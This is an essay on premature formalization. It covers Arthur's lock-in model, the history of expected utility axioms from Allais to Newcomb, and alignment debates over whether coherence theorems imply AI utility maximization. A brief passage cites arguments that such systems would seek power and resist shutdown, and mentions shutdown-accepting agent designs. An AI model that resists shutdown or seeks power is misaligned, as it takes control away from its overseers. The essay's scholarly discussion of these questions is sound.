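### Arthur's model, with two formalisms

The best-known model of this process is in the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which considers two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. The version below replaces the technologies with two rival formalisms, A and B, and is only an illustration. It uses the payoffs Puffert adapts from Arthur, and nobody has measured the corresponding quantities for researchers.

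Researchers arrive one at a time, and each chooses a formalism and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Everyone also benefits from earlier users, who have written lemmas and software and can review new work. If *a* earlier researchers chose A and *b* chose B, the payoffs are:

| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who prefers A | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
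| Researcher who prefers B | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

A researcher who prefers B will still choose A if 8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, which simplifies to *a* − *b* > 20. For example, with 80 users of A and 59 of B, A gives this researcher 16 and B gives 15.9. In general, the lead must exceed the strength of the preference (here 2) divided by the benefit from each earlier user (here 0.1). Once A is 21 users ahead, every new researcher chooses it and its lead grows. The same happens if B gets 21 users ahead.

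Until then, each researcher follows their own preference (we assume this also holds when the payoffs are equal), so the lead goes up or down by one depending on who arrives next. This is a random walk, and one side is certain to reach a lead of 21 eventually. If A is *x* users ahead, it wins with probability (*x* + 21)/42, which is 1/2 with no lead and 2/3 with a lead of seven.

The walk takes 441 arrivals on average, which is more researchers than many small fields will ever have. But lock-in is much faster when people depend more on each other's work. If each earlier user is worth 0.5 instead of 0.1, a lead of five is enough for lock-in, and reaching it takes 25 arrivals on average.

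The size of this benefit also determines how much chance matters. If 60% of researchers prefer B, A can still win. The formula for unequal groups in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, gives a probability of about 1 in 5,000 when A needs a lead of 21, and about 12% when it needs a lead of five. A small field whose members rely heavily on shared theorems and tools is therefore more exposed to luck than a large field whose members work separately.

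Late intervention is expensive in this model. When A is 21 users ahead, a researcher who prefers B loses only 0.1 by choosing B, so a tiny grant could persuade them to choose it. After another hundred researchers have chosen A, the loss is 10.1. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, suggests that a central authority could pay people to explore promising but unpopular options. A funder of alignment research could do the same for a neglected definition, and would pay much less by starting early.

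So far neither formalism is better for everyone. In another of Arthur's examples, all the adopters have the same preferences. A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. A can represent a definition that gives easy theorems immediately, and B one that takes years to develop but goes deeper. The first researcher chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next user, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number. If we treat the value as constant within each group of ten, a hundred researchers who each make the best choice available at the time receive 1,450 in total from A, when they would have received 1,750 from B.

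These results depend on the strong assumptions that nobody can wait for a formalism to improve, that payoffs depend on past users but not future ones, and that nobody owns or promotes either option. Arthur also notes that two technologies can coexist if the benefits of further adoption level off early enough. Two definitions might also coexist if each needs only a few good textbooks and a software library.

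### The reply from Liebowitz and Margolis

The best-known critics of these models are the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They accept that early choices have lasting effects, but they think that lasting, avoidable mistakes are rare. They count an outcome as a failure only if it is "remediable", meaning that people had, or now have, a feasible way to do better after accounting for all the costs of switching. Choosing A was therefore reasonable if nobody could have known that B would improve faster. Anyone who did know could have profited from it. For example, the owner of B could have sold it below cost to the first users and recovered the loss later, when B was worth more. In his second example, Arthur assumes that this cannot happen.

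Liebowitz and Margolis's main case is the competition between the Betamax and VHS video formats. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. VHS used a larger cassette that held more tape, so it could record for longer at the same picture quality. VHS overtook Betamax within months after RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in 1977, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. In Liebowitz and Margolis's account, consumers preferred VHS and Betamax's early lead did not protect it, though many people remember the outcome as the victory of an inferior format.

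Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the most famous alleged case of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David had argued that typists were stuck with QWERTY even though the rival Dvorak layout was much faster. They showed that the experiments behind this claim were dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Puffert thinks how QWERTY first won is still an open question. The answer depends on how much early typing instruction came from manufacturers, who could have taught any layout, and how much came from independent schools that taught QWERTY.

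Puffert's more general answer is that supporters of the theory mostly have imperfect foresight in mind. A market can settle on an option before anyone knows what the alternatives would be worth, and then nobody can correct the mistake. This is very close to premature formalization. Puffert's answer also means that Liebowitz and Margolis could accept many of the same cases but not call them failures.

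Their argument is weaker for research than for video recorders. Nobody owns a definition, so nobody can subsidize its first users and profit later, although a funder or a prominent professor can do part of this job. The people harmed by a bad definition may also not be the ones who would have to replace it. Researchers who keep an inadequate definition of safe shutdown save themselves years of work, while a failed shutdown would harm everyone else. In an encyclopedia entry on the subject, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their conclusion to private markets and write that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

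On the other hand, formalisms are easier to combine than railway gauges, because a researcher can learn two of them and sometimes a theorem connects them. The lambda calculus and Turing machines both remained in use because Church, Kleene and Turing's results let people translate between them. But rival definitions of an alignment concept may not be equivalent, in which case no translation can preserve everything.

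### Telling lock-in from merit

Popularity is poor evidence that a formalism is good, because in Arthur's model every new researcher eventually chooses the winner whether or not it is better. It is no evidence of lock-in either, since a better formalism would also attract everyone. To distinguish the two, one could ask researchers which formalism they would choose if both had the same number of users. In the first example, half would name B even though all the newcomers use A, whereas most would name A if it had survived on merit. The answers would be imperfect, because people understand the formalism they trained in better than its rival.

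Comparing the two after similar amounts of work would be more informative. In the second example, A is worth 20 to the next user after a hundred researchers have developed it, while the untouched B is still worth 4. Comparing those values shows almost nothing about B's potential, since B would be worth 34 after the same effort. Arthur makes this point about cars. Gasoline engines beat steam engines around 1900, but a 1970 NASA study concluded that a modern steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. Liebowitz and Margolis object that nobody can refute a claim about what a neglected technology would have become. This objection is serious for cars but less so for definitions, because a few people could work on a neglected definition for a year and report what they could prove or predict with it.

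If independent researchers arrive at the same formalism, as they did with computability, that is evidence of its merit. So is success on problems that people had chosen before they knew the definition. When users meet a counterexample and explain why it is irrelevant to the definition's purpose, they are defending the definition on merit. If they accept the counterexample but say that too many theorems depend on the definition, they are keeping it at least partly because it would be hard to replace. They may still be right to keep it if replacing it would be more trouble than it is worth, including for people outside the field.

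The most direct evidence would come from making it easier to switch. Suppose someone wrote software that translated every result about A into one about B, and vice versa. Each researcher would then benefit from all the earlier work whichever formalism they chose, so the payoffs in the first example would become 10 + 0.1(*a* + *b*) for the formalism they prefer and 8 + 0.1(*a* + *b*) for the other. Newcomers who prefer B would start choosing it again, however far ahead A was. If they kept choosing A, their preference for B was probably never very strong.

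## What did decision theory gain and lose by adopting axioms?

Researchers have used the axioms of expected utility theory for about eighty years, and in that time the axioms have settled some disputes and misled people in others. The theory's informal idea is that a sensible person considers both how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized this idea in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and published the proof in the second edition three years later.

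### From axioms to expected utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is about preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Modern versions have four axioms: completeness (a person can compare any two lotteries), transitivity, independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better) and continuity. Bowling and colleagues applied the same four to the reward hypothesis.

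The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof constructs these numbers from the person's preferences. Suppose the best outcome is a week in Rome, the worst is nothing, and a good dinner is in between. By continuity, there is some chance of getting the trip rather than nothing that the person likes exactly as much as a guaranteed dinner. If that chance is 30%, we can give the trip a utility of 1, nothing a utility of 0, and the dinner a utility of 0.3.

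By independence, we can replace the dinner in any lottery with a 30% chance of the trip, and the person will like the lottery just as much. Take a lottery with a 20% chance of the trip, a 50% chance of the dinner and a 30% chance of nothing. It is as good as a 35% chance of the trip, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. This number is also the lottery's expected utility. We can reduce every other lottery to some chance of the trip in the same way, and the person prefers the lottery with the highest chance of the trip.

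People often read more into this theorem than it contains. It doesn't imply that anyone calculates utilities or ought to value some things more than others, and it includes no penalty for violating the axioms. The list of axioms also took a few years to become clear. Von Neumann and Morgenstern didn't state independence separately, but they treated equally good options as interchangeable within a lottery, and Edmond Malinvaud pointed out in 1952 that this amounts to the same thing. They did state completeness, though they had doubts about it.

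### Savage's theory and its small worlds

Most decisions don't come with known probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities from preferences as well. He described decisions in terms of states of the world, consequences, and acts, where an act determines a consequence for each state. For example, four tosses of a fair coin have 16 equally likely sequences. Suppose someone would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than if the tosses produce one of five chosen sequences, but would prefer six chosen sequences to rain. For this person, the probability of rain is between 5/16 and 6/16, or roughly 31% to 38%. More tosses would narrow the range.

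According to the philosopher James Joyce, Savage saw his axioms as norms of rationality that people could accept without already believing in expected utility. His theorem would then give them a reason to maximize it. This works only if the axioms are more convincing than the conclusion.

Savage's most famous norm is the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy it now. Baccelli and Hartmann, in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage used this principle only informally, to motivate two separate axioms, and then largely stopped discussing it. One of them is his counterpart of independence. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states must not affect which act is better. The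 businessman prefers buying in both cases, but the axiom also applies when one act is better in some of the remaining states and worse in others.

Savage limited the theory to "small worlds", simplified models that include only what matters for one decision, because he thought it would be "utterly ridiculous" to choose a single plan for every possible future. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. This small world has three acts and two states, since the sixth egg is either good or rotten.

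But Savage had no exact rule for choosing a small world. He also found that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still give different probabilities from a more detailed model. The cook therefore has to decide informally what to include before using the theory.

### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais thought that independence was simply wrong, and in the early 1950s he devised a pair of choices to show it. This version uses Savage's amounts and a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

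| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because they don't want to risk a guaranteed $500,000. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because a 10% chance feels almost as good as an 11% chance and Gamble 4's prize is five times as large.

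No utility function allows both preferences. If u(0), u(0.5) and u(2.5) are the utilities of the three amounts in millions, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means u(0.5) > 0.01u(0) + 0.1u(2.5) + 0.89u(0.5). Subtracting 0.89u(0.5) from both sides gives 0.11u(0.5) > 0.01u(0) + 0.1u(2.5). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means 0.9u(0) + 0.1u(2.5) > 0.11u(0.5) + 0.89u(0). Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives 0.01u(0) + 0.1u(2.5) > 0.11u(0.5), which is the opposite of the inequality from the first preference.

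Savage himself chose Gambles 1 and 4 when he first saw the problem. He then arranged the gambles by ticket, as in the table, and noticed that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice and that the two choices are identical for the other eleven. He decided he would rather have a certain $500,000 than ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had corrected an error.

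Savage probably had corrected an error by his own standards. His table shows a similarity between the two choices that is easy to miss, and he could explain why seeing it changed his mind. But he assumed that he should ignore tickets 12 to 100, which Allais denied. Someone who picks Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after refusing a certain fortune, whereas someone who picks Gamble 4 and gets nothing was always likely to get nothing. Caring about this difference isn't a mistake in arithmetic. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people arguments for both sides in 1974, most of those who had violated the axiom didn't change their choices. To accept the axiom, they would have had to give up an intuition they still held after hearing the case against it.

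One could remove the contradiction by counting "nothing, after refusing a guaranteed fortune" as a different outcome from "nothing". But if an outcome can include any feeling about the choice, almost any pattern of choices can satisfy the axiom.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that the Allais pattern costs people money. His example uses slightly different gambles. A switch selects between A, which pays a certain $1 million, and B, which gives a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A, and a coin toss will decide whether the person plays at all. Before the toss, A offers a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so a typical person pays a penny to switch to B. If the toss goes their way, A now pays a certain $1 million, and they pay another penny to switch back, which leaves them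 two cents poorer with the switch where it started.

The money-pump argument is weaker than it looks, because a person loses two cents for nothing only if they neither expect to switch back nor stick to a plan. Someone who expects to switch back has no reason to pay the first penny. Someone who can stick to a plan pays one penny and gets the gamble they wanted when they made it.

The paradox also led to new theories that are just as exact. In rank-dependent utility theory, which John Quiggin published in 1982, a person starts from the worst outcome and weights each improvement by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the function squares the probability. Gamble 1 is then worth 1 and Gamble 2 is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and Gamble 4 is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. This person chooses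 Gambles 1 and 4, as Allais expected.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. He reported that many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that the probability of black is below 1/3 and the second that it is above 1/3, so together they violate Savage's axioms, which require a single probability for black.

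### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A person can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and a transparent one that contains $1,000. Earlier, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that utility is proportional to money.

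Taking only the closed box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, because the money will probably be there. Taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. If the money is there with probability *p*, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for any value of *p*.

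Both calculations fit Savage's theory, because he required one probability for each state, whichever act the person chooses, but left the choice of states to the user. We could divide Newcomb's problem into states in at least two ways:

| | Money in the box | Box empty | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

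In Newcomb's problem, if the states are the possible contents of the opaque box, taking both boxes is better in every state. If the states are whether the prediction is right, and it has a 99% chance of being right, taking one box has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both.

Someone using Savage's theory needs states that don't depend on the act, but dependence can be causal or evidential. In Newcomb's problem, the choice can't cause money to appear in the box, but it is strong evidence about whether the money is there. The choice is no evidence about whether the prediction is right, since the predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both. But once the box is full or empty, the choice determines whether the prediction was right. Savage's egg example couldn't have revealed this ambiguity, because breaking an egg into a saucer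 neither makes it rotten nor suggests that it is.

Richard Jeffrey had already proposed a theory without Savage's separation of acts from states. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), acts, states and consequences are all propositions. The value of an act A is the sum of P(S | A) × u(A and S) over all states S, where P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the person chooses A. Jeffrey's theory is now called evidential decision theory, and its standard form favors taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

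In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out a rival formula alongside Jeffrey's. They replaced P(S | A) with the probability that S would be the case if the person were to do A. In Newcomb's problem, the person's choice doesn't affect whether the money is there, so the causal formula favors taking both boxes. The two formulas also differ in less exotic cases. Suppose smoking were harmless but a gene caused both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking would then be evidence of having the gene, which could count against smoking in Jeffrey's formula, even though quitting wouldn't remove the gene.

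Critics of the causal theory point out that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars. Gibbard and Harper reply that this predictor rewards irrational people. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favored taking both boxes and 31% favored taking one. Some agent foundations researchers prefer functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017. A person following it chooses the output of their decision procedure that would be best, given that the predictor has modeled the same procedure, and so takes one box.

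### Completeness without comparison

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that much of the theory survives without completeness, which he considered perhaps the most questionable axiom. The other axioms still imply a utility function that gives X a higher number than Y whenever someone prefers X to Y. But we can no longer infer a preference from the numbers, because the function also ranks pairs that the person can't compare. Later economists used a set of functions instead. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) starts from related axioms and shows that removing completeness leads to a convex set of expected utilities instead of one. The person prefers X to Y only when all the functions in the set rank X above Y.

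Being unable to compare two things is different from liking them equally. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a test for this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Suppose someone has no preference between two pots of $10. If we add a dollar to one, they will prefer it, so they were indifferent. But if they have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, they may still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom rules it out. A person who always picks something may still have such a gap, because they might pick arbitrarily.

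Alignment writers nevertheless argued for years that advanced AI systems would have complete preferences and maximize expected utility. Thornley traces this claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. The claim matters because people often use it to argue that such systems will seek power and resist shutdown.

### Yudkowsky's argument from coherence

The best-known version is in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person pays a penny to exchange a slice of mushroom pizza for pineapple, then accepts a free exchange for onion and another for mushroom. They have the same slice as before but a penny less. A series of offers like this is called a money pump, because someone could repeat it until the person ran out of money. The person has followed what decision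 theorists call a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect they care about and better in none.

Yudkowsky also considers a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with $100 million. Suppose he buys a $1 million liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three. Setting aside projects too large for the remaining budget, he can avoid such mistakes only by acting as if he had a consistent price for a life. If he values children's lives more than old people's, he needs a consistent exchange rate between the two groups. Otherwise he could save more people in one group without losing any in the other.

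Yudkowsky concludes from examples like these that an agent that doesn't waste what it wants will look like an expected utility maximizer. A very capable AI may still be wasteful in ways that are too hard to compute, but humans wouldn't notice that waste either.

The hospital example supports less than this. Suppose the administrator can't compare saving two children with saving eight old people. He can still choose any efficient budget, meaning one that no other budget beats for both groups. An observer could calculate an exchange rate from his choice, but on another day the administrator might have chosen a different efficient budget, which would give a different rate. His spending is efficient either way, though he has no fixed ranking of the possible budgets. In a footnote, Yudkowsky accepts that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not theorems.

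### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepts that advanced AI will look like an expected utility maximizer but objects that this means very little. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he shows how to construct a utility function for any behavior. For a robot that only twitches, the function assigns a utility of 1 to each moment when the robot does what it actually does, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. The robot maximizes this function perfectly, but it has no goal in the ordinary sense. Nobody can exploit it, because it wants nothing that they could take away.

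The construction works because the utility function applies to whole histories, including the robot's own actions. If utility could depend only on the state of the world at a given time, the claim would rule out some behavior. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI will care only about such snapshots, and people care about more than that. Defenders of expected utility theory face a similar problem when they answer Allais by adding feelings to the outcomes. The theory becomes compatible with almost any behavior if the outcomes are described in enough detail, and any restriction on the description needs a separate defense.

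Defenders of coherence arguments reply that no realistic training process would make an AI prefer going in circles, because training that rewards results will remove strategies that waste effort. Grace (2021) similarly argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that Shah was wrong to dismiss the connection between coherence and goals. These replies may well be right about the AI systems that companies build, but the first depends on an empirical claim about training, and those who rely on it should give evidence. Shah himself agrees that people are unlikely to build the twitching robot, but he argues that this is a fact about people and doesn't follow from the robot's intelligence.

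### A money pump that fails

Thornley makes a different objection, that the theorem alignment writers were citing doesn't exist. He searched the results they had called coherence theorems for one that connects failure to maximize expected utility with dominated strategies. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in Savage's.

Dutch book arguments show that people whose beliefs violate the laws of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose, but these arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. For example, someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails would give up an apple to receive 0.8 apples whether it lands heads or tails, because they would value that offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. Yudkowsky thought the real argument was Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which links undominated strategies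 to expected utility. According to Thornley, however, Wald's theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

So a defender needs a separate argument that agents with preferential gaps will lose something. The usual one is also a money pump. Suppose an agent has the Fabergé egg and a dollar, and knows that it will receive two offers:

1. It can exchange the egg and the dollar for the wedding album.
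2. If it accepts, it can then exchange the album for the egg without the dollar.

The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, with or without the dollar, so it might accept both offers and lose a dollar for nothing. An agent with complete preferences couldn't lose the dollar this way if it only accepted trades for things it liked at least as much, because the album would need at least as much utility as the egg and the dollar together, but no more than the egg alone.

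Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, the agent refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. It loses nothing, because it never considered the album worse than what it started with.

The policy also never forces the agent to act against its preferences. To do so, it would have to exclude an option X for being worse than some option Z that the agent turned down, and leave only an option Y that is worse than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than Z. Everything on offer would then be worse than Z, and an agent that knew the offers in advance wouldn't have turned Z down.

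This proof assumes the agent can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Thornley argues that if it can't, we should blame the loss on its ignorance rather than its preferences. That seems fair for a test of rationality, but it is less reassuring for real systems, which often don't know what choices they will face.

Shah disputed the title of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* in the comments, where he proved a small money-pump theorem about an agent that names a price for moving from any possible world to any other. If nobody can pump money out of this agent, its preferences can't go in circles. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that avoiding circles isn't enough for expected utility. Shah's theorem also shows how a definition can contain an unstated assumption, since an agent that names a price for every pair of worlds already has complete preferences.

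Shah agreed that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, but thought the definition strange. He argued that an English summary of a theorem always leaves out some conditions, and that readers shouldn't expect a full list. This is true, but some omissions are worse than others. Leaving out completeness makes the result seem to apply to all agents that avoid waste, whereas Wald's theorem covers only those that can already compare all options. The mathematics was correct, but its translation back into English wasn't faithful in the sense used earlier.

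### Do incomplete preferences last?

John Wentworth had once defended incomplete preferences himself. He changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), with David Lorell, and argued that agents with preferential gaps have a reason to get rid of them. In their example, two friends named John and David have to share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. They have the following utilities:

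| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't compare anchovy with either. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to start with anchovy and be offered pepperoni. John vetoes the first change and David vetoes the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. If they agree in advance to give up these vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. David's average utility rises from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2.

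David gains nothing from this deal if the pepperoni offer is twice as likely as the anchovy offer. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a randomized contract. Before any offer arrives, the friends toss a coin to decide whether David gives up his veto. The chance of eating anchovy then stays at 2/3, while the 1/3 chance of mushroom becomes a 1/3 chance of pepperoni, which they both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell argue that, in general, a system with this kind of gap can do better by committing itself to a more complete ranking, and will therefore tend to become a utility maximizer.

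Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in this argument. It assumes that John and David think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they accept or veto an offer. It also requires them to have the same beliefs about which offers will come. And some conflicts leave them nothing to exchange. For example, if a rescue boat has room for only one of them, neither has a reason to give up his veto over the other's rescue.

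Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, answers the main argument with a formal choice rule. His agent compares whole plans and never picks one worse than another it could have had. He proves that such an agent can keep its preferential gaps and still avoid dominated plans, even under uncertainty. In the pizza example, the pair would accept both offers because each of them prefers that plan to vetoing everything. They wouldn't need to agree on whether anchovy is better than pepperoni.

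Wentworth and Lorell could reply that choosing the plan is the same as signing the contract. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one critic similarly objects that under Petersen's rule the agent in effect completes its preferences all at once, at the first step. Petersen distinguishes between what an agent may choose and what it happens to choose. He imagines a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. He also considers agents that don't know what choices lie ahead. They fill no gaps in their preferences if no new options appear, and only a limited number if new ones do.

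The two sides now agree on most of the mathematics. They disagree about whether an agent that has chosen a plan still has incomplete preferences, and the answer depends on the purpose. The plan is enough to predict what the agent will do next. But Thornley hopes to make AI systems accept shutdown by designing agents that don't favor one outcome over another, and for that purpose it matters that the agent could have chosen differently.

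### A gap in Savage's own theory

Both sides of the debate had mostly assumed that agents who maximize expected utility avoid dominated choices. In April 2026, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* showed that this assumption fails in Savage's theory when there are infinitely many states.

Savage let any set of states count as an event. If we can number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, his axioms then imply that each single state has a probability of zero, although together they have a probability of one. Suppose that act G is better than act F in every state, by 1 unit of utility in state 1, 1/2 in state 2, 1/3 in state 3, and so on. The first million states have a total probability of zero, and G is better by less than a millionth in all the others, so the expected gain from choosing G is less than a millionth. The same argument works for any larger number, so the expected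 gain is zero, and F and G have the same expected utility.

*Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 ICML paper, similarly shows that an agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still be indifferent between an act and another that is better in every state. This has few practical consequences. The problem requires infinitely many outcomes, so it doesn't arise in Savage's small worlds with only a handful. Mathematicians can also avoid it by allowing fewer events and requiring probabilities to add up over infinite sums as well as finite ones. But the result is a problem for alignment writers who treated expected utility as the only way for any agent to avoid waste.

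### Clarity and lock-in

Allais's paradox was mostly a gain. Independence had been an unstated part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, and making it explicit let people with opposite intuitions see exactly where they disagreed. The axioms may also have entrenched expected utility, since many textbooks still present it as the standard of rational choice decades after rank-dependent theories became available. But supporters of expected utility have arguments for independence, as Savage did, so it is hard to tell how much of the theory's standing comes from habit.

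In Newcomb's problem, the axioms led to a clear improvement. This strange example exposed a question that Savage had unknowingly left open. Nobody had to give up a large body of work to answer it, and philosophers now develop causal and evidential theories side by side. But it took fifteen years to find the question, partly because everyone's examples resembled the cook and the eggs.

Having completeness as a separate axiom helped economists, because Aumann could remove it and see what remained, but alignment writers overlooked this assumption. They cited theorems that already assumed complete preferences in support of expected utility, and concluded that advanced AI had to have such preferences. This was premature formalization, but there is less evidence of lock-in. Petersen published his formal alternative six months after Thornley's essay, so switching can't have been very hard. The writers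 had mainly missed an option that economists had known about since 1962. The theorems don't show whether training will give AI systems complete preferences. Researchers would have to test trained systems, for instance by adding a small bonus to one of two options and checking whether the system's choice changes.

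## What did economics gain and lose by becoming mathematical?

Economists adopted expected utility theory while much of the rest of their subject was also becoming mathematical. In the 1930s a leading economist could still make a major argument mostly in prose, but by the 1970s journal editors had little interest in ideas that nobody had modeled. Economics is a useful comparison for alignment because economists formalized ideas from ordinary life, such as saving, confidence and competition, and because enough time has passed to see what happened to the ideas that didn't fit the models.

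### Keynes in two curves

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes argued that an economy can settle at a level of spending too low to employ everyone who wants to work. The book bewildered many economists, and several of them soon tried to restate it as a few equations. The version that lasted was John Hicks's, in *Mr. Keynes and the "Classics"* (1937).

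Hicks used three relationships. Businesses invest less when the interest rate is higher. People save more when their incomes are higher. They also want to hold more money when their incomes are higher, because they buy more, and less money when the interest rate is higher, because the money they hold earns no interest.

He then drew two curves on a graph of income against the interest rate. The IS curve shows the combinations at which investment equals saving. It slopes downward because a lower interest rate leads to more investment, and income then has to rise until saving matches it. The other curve, which Hicks called LL and later economists called LM, shows the combinations at which people want to hold exactly the money that exists. It slopes upward because people want to hold more money when their incomes are higher, and the interest rate has to rise to offset this. The point where the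 curves cross determines income and the interest rate.

For example, suppose people save a fifth of their income *Y*, and investment is 300 − 20*i*, where *i* is the interest rate in percent. People want to hold 0.5*Y* − 40*i* in money, and 300 is available. The IS curve is then *Y* = 1,500 − 100*i* and the LM curve is *Y* = 600 + 80*i*, so income is 1,000 and the interest rate is 5%. Now suppose businesses become more optimistic and want to invest 36 more at every interest rate. The effect depends on the shape of the LM curve:

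| Demand for money | LM curve | New income | New interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on income | Vertical | 1,000 | 6.8% |
| Depends on income and the interest rate | Rising | 1,080 | 6% |
| Unlimited at 5% | Flat | 1,180 | 5% |

The top row shows what Hicks called the "classical" theory, in which extra investment only raises the interest rate. The bottom row shows Keynes's startling claim that extra investment raises employment without raising the interest rate. Hicks thought the real curve was nearly flat at low incomes and nearly vertical at high ones. The interest rate has a floor because long-term lenders risk a loss if rates rise, so they won't accept a rate near zero. Keynes was therefore right about deep slumps, and the older theory was roughly right about booms.

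This was a gain because a quarrel that had filled books became partly a question about the slope of one curve, which economists could try to measure. Students could also work out the effect of a policy in a few minutes. If the central bank in the example increases the quantity of money from 300 to 390, income rises to 1,100 and the interest rate falls to 4%, but on the flat part of the curve the same policy changes neither.

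### What the curves left out

In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), a reply to his critics, Keynes gave a different account of what was new in his book. He emphasized uncertainty, which he distinguished from risk. A roulette player knows the odds, but nobody had any basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or of a particular copper price in twenty years. "We simply do not know," he wrote. *Risk and uncertainty* (Dow, 2019) explains that Keynes saw quantifiable risk as the special case.

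People still have to make decisions, so they assume that the future will resemble the present and copy one another. These conventions have little basis and can collapse without warning. When they do, people want the safety of money, and the interest rate measures how much someone has to pay them to give it up. Keynes added that whatever makes people pessimistic about investments also tends to make them hoard money.

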